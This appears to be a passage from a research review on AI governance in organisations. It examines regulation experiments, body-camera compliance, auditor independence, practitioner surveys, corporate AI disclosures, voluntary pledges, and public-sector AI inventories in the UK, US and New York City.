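- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress under which companies would have to disclose how they used AI and report its effects to a government agency
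- the approach of the federal agency that regulated their own industry
- existing law, such as the law on negligence and employment discrimination
- a new California law on data privacy

On average, managers planned to use AI in 3.4 business processes in the following year. Reading about the bill reduced that number by 0.55, or about 16%. The reminder of existing law reduced it by more, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The passage about the industry's own agency had no significant effect. The reductions came mainly from companies with revenue below $10 million, which have fewer resources for dealing with regulation.

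The managers also rated the importance of five ethical issues. All four legal passages increased their concern about safety and accidents, but none significantly increased concern about layoffs. Concern about bias rose significantly only among managers who had read about their own agency. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), the version published in a law and economics journal, describes a trade-off in which managers care more about ethical issues but intend to adopt less AI.

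The four groups' agreement on safety is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers compared all four with the same control group. If that control group happened to include unusually few people who worried about accidents, all four groups would look more concerned by comparison. In *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, their Brookings summary for a wider audience, the researchers acknowledge that not every effect on ethical concern was significant and that they measured intentions, not behaviour.

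A bigger limitation is that none of the survey questions was about safeguards, such as testing a tool for bias, telling applicants about it or letting an auditor examine it. The closest question was about how managers would divide an AI budget. Managers who read about the bill gave 3 percentage points more to developing an AI strategy, which on average received about 15% of the budget. They took most of this from training employees to use AI and buying software from vendors. If real companies did the same, regulation might improve their AI strategies but leave their employees less able to use AI.

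The result about existing law is the most interesting, because the passage contained nothing new and the law applied to these managers whether or not they read it. The reminder still changed their plans, which suggests that general law deters careless use less than it could because managers are not thinking about it. This is probably still true of many employers. The 16% figure, however, comes from 2019, when AI laws were mostly proposals and a manager might have been reading about one for the first time. The survey also has little bearing on police departments, which do not weigh the cost of regulation against profit.

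### Officers who decide when a rule applies

An organisation can adopt a strict rule and still let its staff decide when to follow it. Trials of police body cameras give some idea of how much this discretion matters. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, analysed ten trials with 2,122 officers in eight police departments. Each week, the researchers randomly chose the shifts in which officers would wear cameras, covering 4,915 shifts. When wearing cameras, officers were supposed to start recording as soon as they got out of the car to deal with the public, and to tell people that they were on camera. The few exceptions included serious sexual violence cases and meetings with informants.

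The outcome was how often, per arrest, officers reported using physical force beyond handcuffing. On average across the ten trials, cameras made no difference. But officers had not always followed the protocol. Some departments had openly let them decide when to record, and camera data revealed other breaches, such as shifts with no footage. Ariel and colleagues therefore divided the sites into three groups based on compliance.

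| Number of sites | What officers did | Use of force in camera shifts, compared with shifts without cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Followed the protocol in all shifts | 37% lower |
| 4 | Used their own discretion in all shifts | No detectable difference |
| 3 | Used their own discretion in camera shifts, but left cameras off in the other shifts | 71% higher |

The researchers randomised shifts within each site, but not which sites would let officers use their discretion. Departments that made their officers follow the protocol may also have had stricter supervisors, and cameras may have worked better there for that reason. Ariel and colleagues planned the comparison between groups of sites in advance, so they did not find the pattern by searching the data, but each group had only three or four sites.

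The 71% increase may also exaggerate how much more violent the officers became. Officers who know there is footage may report force they would otherwise have left out. The rate of force per arrest would also rise if officers with cameras were less likely to make arrests, as they were in an experiment in Mesa, Arizona, that Ariel and colleagues cite. However, both effects should also have been present at the three sites that followed the protocol, where reported force still fell.

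Results from other cities are mixed. The Policing Project's *Do Body-Worn Cameras Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?* contrasts Las Vegas, where officers with cameras used less force and received fewer complaints, with Washington, D.C., where cameras had no significant effect on either. It also mentions that in a multi-site trial led by Ariel, people assaulted officers with always-on cameras more often, on average. A strict recording rule may therefore increase the risk of assault for officers who follow it.

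The closest equivalent in police use of AI is the search log. If a face-matching program records every search automatically, detectives cannot hide the embarrassing ones from an inspector, as they could if they chose what to record. The case for removing discretion plausibly carries over, as does the method of checking compliance with data that the equipment collects by itself. The 37% reduction does not carry over, because a camera is supposed to work partly by making suspects who know about it behave better, and a suspect does not usually know that a detective is searching for his face.

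### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Complete records are of limited use if the person examining them has a reason to overlook problems. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports the results to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

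Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, even though the system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, less than it would cost to take and analyse all the samples at most plants, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

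The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left about half under the existing system and changed four things for the rest:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
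3. They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where or when.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, such as soot and dust, but the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits, often just below them.

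Under the reform, plants could no longer choose their auditors, and someone might check the auditors' work. This reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new rules, reporting more pollution, so better auditors cannot explain the whole improvement.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). A few extremely high readings at plants under the old system contributed to this difference, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due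 to chance. Duflo and colleagues think this pattern arose because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so plants slightly over them had less to fear.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they cannot tell how much each one contributed. The pollution levels in auditors' reports jumped when the accuracy payments began, which is some evidence that the payments helped, but this was a comparison over time, not a randomised one. The changes also probably depend on one another. Random rechecks are a weak incentive for accuracy if plants can still reward lenient auditors with more business, and a higher fee on its own could just make auditors richer.

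A bias audit that an employer commissions and pays for creates the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old system. The main lesson from Gujarat, that an auditor's independence depends on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor, should therefore apply to AI, including when a police chief picks a friendly consultant to review the department's face searches. But AI audits are harder to recheck. The engineering colleges could take their own samples at the plant, whereas anyone rechecking a bias audit needs the employer's data on applicants. If the employer chooses which data to provide, two honest auditors can reach the same wrong answer. For face searches, an inspector could draw a random sample of cases, but only if detectives had logged them all.

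Honest auditing did not make more plants submit their audits. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants under the new system submitted none, similar to the proportion under the old one, although some of them may not have been legally required to. The plants that cut their pollution had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. An employer whose regulator never acts on a bias audit would have much less reason to fix its hiring tool, even if the audit was honest.

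## Surveys and interviews: what people inside companies report

Most of what researchers know about how companies handle AI comes from asking the people who work there. An employee can describe things outsiders never see, such as a bias test that her manager cancelled to meet a launch date. But she may not know what other departments do, and she has little reason to tell a stranger that she skipped a test herself.

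### Whom researchers have asked

Deng and colleagues began their review with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and followed citations until they found nothing new. The 161 studies they included date from 2019 to August 2025. All nine authors had published papers that qualified, so starting with papers they knew favored their own circle's work, but at least 116 of the studies came from the later searches. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research. Microsoft sells AI and makes one of the bias-testing toolkits that the review discusses, so it benefits if companies appear to be making progress. The review does report progress, but it gives at least as much space to what companies still fail to do.

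The 106 interview papers had an average of 27 participants each. That is enough to learn how a safeguard fails, but too few to estimate what share of companies have it. The participants were also heavily American, though the review gives conflicting figures. In one passage, 130 of the 161 studies (81%) included people from the United States, and in another, 38% did. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia.

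The participants' jobs matter more than their nationality for judging organizations that use AI. Most were engineers, designers and specialists in responsible AI, who tend to work for companies that build AI systems. Deng and colleagues point out that researchers have paid less attention to lawyers, compliance officers and procurement staff. These employees would probably make many of the important decisions at an employer that rents a hiring tool. Deng and colleagues also excluded studies that looked only at public-sector developers, so the review provides little evidence about police departments.

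### Progress and what holds it back

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no fairness issues. Those who tested for bias often did so because one colleague cared or a failure had become public. Since 2023, more developers have described established testing procedures, jobs dedicated to responsible AI, and regular use of free software toolkits that measure bias. A few employers count good documentation towards performance targets.

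Much of the evidence for this trend comes from comparing different people at different times. A 2024 survey found more concern about fairness than a 2019 one, but the two had different samples and designs, as the 2024 paper notes. Researchers can also now recruit people who work full-time on responsible AI, and such people will naturally report more of it. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They perceived a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, but their perceptions don't show whether companies ran more tests.

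The barriers have changed less. More than 120 of the papers report that even people assigned to this work often lack the training to do it well, and more than 120 report that companies prioritize building and launching products over it. Over 100 describe guidelines and tools that are too general to use in daily work. Start-ups struggle most because they are trying to survive and have no dedicated team.

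Poor training can make a safeguard almost worthless, but a survey of whether practitioners test for bias would still count it. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding any of them, then picked some to argue that their system was fair. Others tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, which often fails because other information, such as a career break or a hobby, can reveal it.

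### Preparing for a law that has not arrived

Employees who want money for safeguards have found it effective to cite regulation. According to Deng and colleagues, staff tell their managers that the company needs this work to operate in regulated markets, which presents an ethical request as a way to avoid a business risk. The argument works especially well at companies with established legal and compliance departments, which already know how to get a budget for such work. Employees can also cite laws that are still pending. Companies often write internal policies and create specialist jobs because they expect scrutiny, before anyone can enforce a rule.

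About a dozen of the 161 studies support this finding directly, and far more describe a lack of company support. The evidence also comes largely from the employees who made the argument, and they may not know everything that persuaded their managers. Still, the finding fits the experiment in which reading about regulation changed managers' plans, and it extends to safeguards, which that experiment did not cover.

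Companies may prepare for a law before it applies, which makes voluntary practice hard to identify. Suppose an employer in Germany began testing its recruitment software for bias in 2025. The EU AI Act's duties for deployers of such tools do not start until December 2027, so a survey would count the tests as voluntary. But if the employer is preparing for the 2027 deadline, its tests are very weak evidence of what it would do without the Act. An American company that sells in Europe might do the same, and then a comparison between the two regions would understate the Act's effect.

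A repeal would help separate the motives. In Colorado, for example, a researcher could check whether companies that prepared for the state's original, broader AI law have kept their safeguards. If most have, either the law was not their main reason for adopting them or the safeguards turned out to be worth having anyway.

Preparation can also be merely "symbolic compliance", which Deng and colleagues warn of, meaning committees and documents that satisfy a regulator without changing what the company does. This is close to proxy compliance. The scholar Lauren Edelman showed that after the United States passed laws against discrimination at work, human resources departments built compliance structures that could become disconnected from real reform. Courts have treated such procedures as evidence of diligence even where the underlying practices stayed the same. The risk may be greater when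 the law is still a draft, because a company can set up a committee without knowing what it will have to prove.

### Eighty per cent, or fourteen

Survey results on responsible AI depend heavily on what the researchers count. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 303 people who worked in product management and used generative AI, either in their own work or in the products they managed. A product manager typically decides what a software team builds and in what order. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and received $4 each. Only 49% described themselves as product managers, and most of the rest worked in related marketing, design or engineering jobs. Just over half lived in the United States.

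The survey listed eight responsible practices and asked which ones respondents had adopted.

| What counts as responsible practice | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| At least one of the eight | About 80% |
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Asking about the data or model to learn its limits | 38.3% |
| Documenting data or models, or similar transparency work | 30.7% |
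| Using methods that help explain the model's output | 30.4% |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing the generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the system misbehave) | 14.2% |
| None of the eight | 19.8% |

The survey results support both the claim that four in five respondents act responsibly and the claim that three in four do not audit their tools. Each of the eight practices was reported by fewer than half of respondents, and the average respondent reported 2.6 of them. The most common practice, considering privacy, is also the easiest to satisfy. Smith and colleagues point out that it can be as simple as reading an AI model's terms of service.

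They explain the pattern by what each practice requires. A manager can ask a question about a model on her own, but an audit needs specialists, time and her superiors' approval. In 25 separate interviews with American product managers, some said promotion depended on releasing products, so a safeguard that delayed a release could hurt their careers. Others assumed somebody else had already checked. "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," said one. Earlier studies had found that engineers see product managers as the people who decide on ethical questions, but the product managers in these interviews looked to their own bosses to decide.

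Privacy may also lead the table because privacy law is older and better enforced than any law on AI. Privacy came first in all four studies in Deng and colleagues' review that compared how practitioners rank different concerns. Many European practitioners said they had learned about responsible AI through the EU's data protection law. Privacy work is both the cheapest practice in the survey and the one most backed by law, and the survey doesn't show which of these made it popular.

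Smith and colleagues also found that all eight practices were more common where respondents reported committed leaders, written principles or a generative AI policy. Clear incentives, such as rewards for doing the work, were associated with all but two of the practices, privacy and transparency. The abstract overstates the result when it describes some practices as up to fourteen times more likely under good conditions. The figure is an odds ratio of 14.44, for adversarial testing at companies with a policy. If 5% of respondents without a policy reported such testing, that ratio would imply about 43% of those with one did, which is between eight and nine times the share. The link may not be causal, because the same person reported both the policy and the practice, and someone who tends to answer yes will do so for both.

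Some respondents may have ticked answers carelessly. When asked what made responsible use difficult, 76.6% chose a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like, and 27.4% chose "none". Those add up to 104%, so either about a dozen people gave contradictory answers or one figure is wrong.

The 25.4% audit figure is a share of individual respondents. The share of companies that audit could be well above that, because a product marketer who has never audited anything may work at a company with a dedicated audit team. Flattering answers, on the other hand, inflate the figure. Google funded the research, and a large Californian technology company circulated the interview invitation, which may have drawn in people who already cared about the subject. Even so, Smith and colleagues conclude that outside pressure, including regulation, may be necessary before companies reward this work.

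### Policies, tests and notices

Surveys of whole organisations avoid some of these problems, and the best ones ask about policies and practices separately. Hong Kong's Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), which enforces the territory's privacy law, did this in *The Privacy Commissioner’s Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026). The 60 organisations included banks, shops, schools and government departments. In all, 57 used AI, and 24 used it with personal data. PCPD's 2025 round also happened to cover 60 organisations and find 24 that used AI with personal data.

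| Among the 24 organisations using AI with personal data | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested the system before launch | 23 | 23 |
| Trained employees | 18 | 20 |
| Audited or independently assessed it regularly | 11 | 15 |
| Discussed AI at board level | 19 | 13 |
| Had an AI policy | 15 | 12 |
| Mentioned AI in the notice given to people whose data they collect | 7 | 7 |

In 2026, more organisations audited their systems than had an AI policy, so at least three were auditing without one. A researcher who judged practice by policies alone would have missed them and concluded that governance was getting worse, even though auditing was increasing. The count also depends on what qualifies as a policy, since only 12 organisations had an AI policy but 17 had rules or guidelines on staff use of generative AI.

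The changes between years involve only a few organisations. PCPD reports a fall in policies of about 13 percentage points, but this amounts to three organisations, and the 2026 round included industries that the 2025 round did not. The near-perfect score for testing should also be read with some caution, because the published results do not show whether a test was a careful check for bias or a quick trial, and the organisations were answering a regulator's questions.

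The last row may be the most revealing. All 24 organisations gave people a notice explaining what they would use the data for, the kind of notice Hong Kong's privacy law requires, but 17 of the notices did not mention AI. Adding a sentence about it would have cost almost nothing, so cost cannot explain the omission as it might explain a missing audit. The organisations may not have thought of it, or they may have preferred not to raise the subject.

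Larger surveys find that more firms have adopted safeguards, but they measure adoption more vaguely. OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, not all of which uses AI. Nearly 90% said that their firm had at least one safeguard, such as regular audits, a complaints channel or, most commonly, guidelines. The OECD says that researchers still need to measure whether these safeguards work. Among managers whose firms used the software, 28% saw a problem with unclear accountability when it made a wrong decision.

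Responsibility for AI can be unclear even in financial firms, which already answer to specialist regulators and often have plenty of formal governance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 84% of firms said they had an accountable person for their AI framework, and over half reported nine or more governance measures. But most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. If a loan model goes wrong at such a firm, each could reasonably expect another to deal with it.

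### Asking someone else at the same company

A company's survey answers depend on which employee responds. Between February and May 2025, interviewers for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) called 3,500 businesses and asked for the person responsible for technology. In DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, 84% of the businesses that used AI reported at least some human input or checking of its output, 67% reported a significant amount, and only 2% reported none. But respondents could only describe the AI use they knew about. DSIT acknowledges that its survey could not capture tools that staff use unofficially, which are probably checked the least. Respondents may also be wrong about official tools, as many employers were when they told the ICO that humans made their hiring decisions.

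Even estimates of how many businesses use AI differ widely. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees reported using it, while 55% of working people said they used it for work or education. A separate survey of senior executives put the share of UK firms using AI at 71%. Differences in questions and samples account for some of the gap, but ONS also suggests that employees may be using AI tools independently. Large businesses were much more likely than small ones to say they did not know how extensively they used AI, and a business that does not know this cannot reliably report how well it checks the results.

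None of these surveys checked the answers against test results, training logs or case files. When GAO checked records at the FBI, it found that far fewer staff had completed facial recognition training than officials' statements had suggested. People rarely invent failures, so a low reported rate of responsible practice is usually more believable than a high one. The 19.8% of product managers and their colleagues who admitted to doing nothing are probably telling the truth, and some of the other 80% may also have done nothing. Hong Kong's figure on notices is more reliable than either of these, because anyone who receives a notice can see whether it mentions AI.

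## Counting what is published: company reports, pledges and government registers

Researchers can also read what organisations publish instead of surveying them, and have done so for thousands of companies and for whole governments. An organisation cannot drop out of such a study by ignoring a questionnaire.

Researchers start with a fixed list of indicators, usually yes-or-no questions such as whether a company has a policy on human oversight of AI. They then search each company's annual reports, policies and web pages for evidence on each indicator and score what they find.

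A company that publishes nothing about a safeguard may still use it. Suppose one employer has a recruiter check every rejection but never mentions this in public, while another lets software reject people unchecked. Both score zero for human oversight. If the published policies are real, the count is therefore a minimum for the number of companies with a policy, but not a maximum. How strongly silence suggests that a company lacks a safeguard also depends on the safeguard. A complaints line is useless if nobody knows about it, so a company that has one will normally advertise it. The same company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its systems from thieves.

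### Nearly 3,000 companies

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, is the largest count of this kind. The foundation is the charitable arm of a news and information company, and UNESCO is the UN agency for education, science and culture. The report covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, including 338 materials producers, 328 utilities and 278 energy companies. Only 355 are in information technology, so most of the sample are probably companies that use AI but do not sell it.

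A large language model read the companies' public documents. It could record an answer only where a document stated the fact explicitly, and unclear or incomplete evidence counted as "insufficient information". Analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample. Companies could also correct and add to their entries, but the foundation thanks only 14 for actively sharing their practices, so the results describe almost entirely what the model found in public documents.

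| What the company reported publicly | Share of the 2,972 companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any impact assessment covering AI | 28% |
| Adherence to a governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Controls to reduce bias | 9% |
| A human rights impact assessment | 7% |
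| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |
| A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% |

The number of companies drops most sharply between those that report having a plan and those that show how it works. Of the 836 companies that reported an impact assessment, about 240 also reported a policy on human oversight. Roughly 130 others promised human oversight but reported no assessment of what the humans should watch for.

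Companies rarely report outside checks. Only 2% of the companies with bias controls, or about five in the whole sample, cited a third-party audit. In Hong Kong, by contrast, 15 of 24 organisations told the privacy regulator that they regularly audited or independently assessed their AI. Some of that gap must come from checks that companies do but don't publish. The rest could arise because the Hong Kong question wasn't limited to bias or to outside auditors, and because organisations wanted to look good to the regulator.

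The complaints figure covers only employees, so it doesn't show whether a rejected applicant or a wrongly accused shopper has a way to complain. Of the roughly 68 companies that qualified, about a quarter only pointed to their general whistleblowing channel. Other companies may have a similar channel that doesn't mention AI, and the study would not have counted them.

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO state in the same passage that 28.7% of companies follow a governance framework and that nearly nine in ten name none. Only the 13% figure fits the second statement. Elsewhere in their results, 28.7% is the share of companies with impact assessments that also have a human oversight policy.

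More than half of the companies that named a framework named the EU AI Act, although nearly half of those citing it operate outside the EU. The foundation and UNESCO see this as a strong case for mandatory reporting, because companies appear more likely to follow a framework with legal force. That may be true, but companies that sell AI in Europe have to follow the Act, so citing it is hardly a voluntary commitment for them. Only 12% of the companies that named a framework, or about 45 in a sample of almost 3,000, cited the main voluntary alternative, a risk management framework from the US government's standards agency.

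Large companies publish much more. Among those worth at least $50 billion, 60% had an AI strategy, compared with 33% of those worth under $2 billion. Large companies can afford specialists, but they also produce more documents about everything, so a search is more likely to find something. The researchers favoured large companies when choosing the sample, so a typical company probably publishes less than the table suggests.

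Results can depend as much on how strictly researchers define an indicator as on what companies publish. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (July 2026) covered 200 of the world's most influential digital technology companies, none of which provided evidence of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment covering the AI it develops, buys or uses. Yet about 200 companies in the larger study reported some kind of human rights assessment. The word "comprehensive" probably accounts for most of the difference, because some companies in the Alliance's report also reported assessments but gave little information about which AI functions they had reviewed, whom the AI might affect or what they had found. The Alliance works with investors who press companies on AI ethics, so it has a reason to use a strict definition, but nobody can judge an assessment without those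 details.

### Companies that signed a pledge

A company that signs a public pledge gives outsiders something more definite to check. The EU's AI Pact encourages organisations to prepare for the AI Act before its deadlines. It has more than 3,200 members, and over 230 have made voluntary pledges. Of these pledgers, 18% only deploy AI and 63% both provide and deploy it. According to the European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, every pledger has started internal work on AI governance, identifying systems that the Act is likely to treat as high-risk, and teaching staff about AI. More than half went further, for example by sharing free training or helping smaller firms.

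A 100% rate for starting work is easy to reach, since one meeting about high-risk systems would count. The account relies on the pledgers' own reports, and the Commission, which runs the Pact, does not mention any outside check of those reports. The pledgers are also preparing for a law, so their efforts are not purely voluntary.

Outsiders have looked much more closely at the promises AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Most of these companies develop AI models, so the scores are useful here mainly for comparison. Two researchers independently judged all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on about three quarters of them, and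 settled the rest with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, such as "advancing privacy".

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), and Apple lowest, with four (13.3%). Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off, while the others had signed more than 15 months before it.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who steals them to run it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because no company met more than two of the three indicators, and with 11 companies at zero the average could not have been above 21%.

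The next weakest area was third-party reporting, meaning rewards for outsiders who find and report flaws. Companies averaged 34.4%, and eight scored zero. A company with a low score for weight security might still protect its weights well and not publish how, because the details could help a thief. But a reward works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that published nothing about one almost certainly did not offer one.

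High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

The companies promised to report publicly on their models, but they did not promise to publish evidence that they had kept their other commitments, so they may have done more than the scores suggest. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the pledge had changed anything, because a company that already tested its models before signing would score the same as one that started because of the pledge. The White House had created no way to monitor the promises. Still, these were some of the most closely watched companies in the world, and on average there was public evidence for only about half of what they had promised. An ordinary employer with a page of AI principles on its website has far less reason to document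 what it does.

### Britain's register, first voluntary and then compulsory

Government registers allow a better test of the effect of compulsion, because Britain has run one that was voluntary at first and later became mandatory for central departments. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in November 2021, public bodies fill in a template explaining what an algorithmic tool does and why they use it. The government publishes the completed records on GOV.UK. For more than two years, public bodies could choose whether to fill one in. In February 2024, the government announced that central departments would have to, and it phased in the requirement from March.

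| Date | Records published |
|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | About 6 |
| Early May 2025 | 59 |
| April 2026 | 125 |
| Latest count | 155 |

The first two figures come from Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), which counted 59 records, 53 of them new in the previous 12 months. The count for April 2026 is from *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. The latest count is from GOV.UK's technical page *Document type*, which gives the number of records in the site's search index.

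Departments published few records at first. In November 2024, nine months after the announcement, technology secretary Peter Kyle admitted to The Guardian that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about algorithms, as the law firm Burges Salmon recounts. Departments then began publishing records much faster. By the end of 2025, almost two years after the announcement, they had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March that year, according to the Government Digital Service.

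Growing use of AI cannot explain most of this increase. Public bodies produced about six records in two and a half years under the voluntary system, and they have produced about 150 since. But other things changed besides the requirement to publish. The government had a team helping public bodies write records, and the minister's embarrassment may also have pushed departments to publish. Of 36 records published in the months before May 2025, ten came from local government and the devolved administrations, which did not have to publish. Help and attention evidently persuaded some of these bodies to do so anyway.

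The rule is fairly weak, because it is government policy rather than an Act of Parliament, and a department that ignores it does not face a fine. Each department also makes its own list of tools, and must publish only those that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect the public. Some of the published entries are innocuous, such as the supercomputer that the Met Office uses to forecast the weather. The target for 2025 left out the many public bodies attached to departments. Local police forces, as part of the wider public sector, can still choose whether to publish.

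### American federal inventories

The US federal government required AI inventories from the start, so there is no voluntary period to compare them with. Near the end of his first term, President Trump ordered agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress later put the requirement into law. The rules on what agencies must report have since become clearer. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a report by the Brookings think tank, found that 21 agencies reported uses in 2023 and 41 in 2025. Agencies reported more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023.

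Part of this increase comes from better reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, a rise that accounts for more than a quarter of the government's total increase. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said that neither the agency's strategy nor its actual use of AI had changed much. She said it had started to include research projects after the reporting requirements changed and it received feedback on its 2024 list.

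The Justice Department reported four uses of AI in 2023, about 240 in 2024 and 315 in 2025, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. Few departments could adopt more than 200 AI systems in a year, so the 2023 list must have left out many. MeriTalk reported that the FBI, which is part of the department, went from 19 uses in 2024 to 50 in 2025, of which 27 support law enforcement.

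The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the border and immigration agencies, listed 238 AI uses for 2025. Law enforcement accounted for 86 of them, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The department has a poor record of completing its list. In early 2024, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the department did not check whether it had described its uses correctly. A year later, the department's inspector general, its independent internal watchdog, found that it had initially omitted 66 uses, including the facial recognition system of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Officials had also documented 13 uses at least a year late, Biometric Update reported.

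An annual list can be months out of date even when it is published on time. Border and immigration officers began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records, in May 2025. The department did not list it until January 2026, after the news site 404 Media had revealed it, according to FedScoop. In July 2026, FedScoop reported that ICE had used another tool in immigration interviews for a full year before it appeared in the inventory. The department also deleted, without explanation, its entry for a tool that helped staff sort customers' queries and summarise their concerns.

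The inventories exclude the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, so some uses of AI never appear in them. The Department of Justice also withheld some information from its 2024 list because it was sensitive for law enforcement.

For the riskiest uses, called "high-impact", agencies must list the system and also describe how they tested it, how they assessed its effects, how they monitor it and how people can appeal. Brookings found that over 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked at least some of this information. That figure includes entries with only one blank box, so it does not mean that 85% had no safeguards. But when the box for testing is blank, readers cannot tell whether the agency forgot to fill it in or never ran the test.

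Agencies can also avoid these questions by deciding that a use is not high-impact. Since 2025, the label has applied only where the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects. The Biden administration's test also covered AI that significantly influenced an outcome. Brookings identified 32 uses that lost their high-risk status between the two lists, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. Some of these help FBI field offices prioritize threats. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

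That reasoning could exempt a lot of police AI. An agency whose policy treats a face match as only an investigative lead can argue that no match is ever the principal basis for an arrest, whatever its officers do in practice. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process.

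The high-impact label brought more obligations in spring 2026, when agencies had to bring high-impact uses up to minimum standards or stop them. Around the deadline, several agencies changed their inventories. Some added detail about their safeguards, which was the rule's purpose, and some removed the high-impact label. Because the deadline applied only to labelled systems, agencies had a reason to remove the label, though doing so may have been justified in particular cases.

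### New York City's agencies

A 2021 law requires New York City agencies to report every year on algorithmic tools that help them make decisions with a material effect on the public. An outside auditor has checked the arrangements behind this register. NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) shows the total rising from 31 tools in 2022 to 46, then 55, and then 86 in 2025.

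Of the 58 agencies that took part in 2025, 39 reported no tools. A reported zero is more useful than a company's silence because an auditor can test it. The police department listed three tools, while the public schools listed seven. The police department's count may be correct under the law's definition, but the public cannot confirm this from the register alone.

New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli examined AI governance at a sample of New York City agencies, including the police, in 2023. His follow-up audit of August 27, 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out each of his three recommendations. The city relied on agencies to report their own tools and still had no complete inventory, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). It also had no formal process for complaints from the public. Agencies had to report their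 tools, but they took part in risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis", and the assessment process was still in development in April. Smart Cities Dive reported that the city had not yet set requirements for approving tools, or any procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

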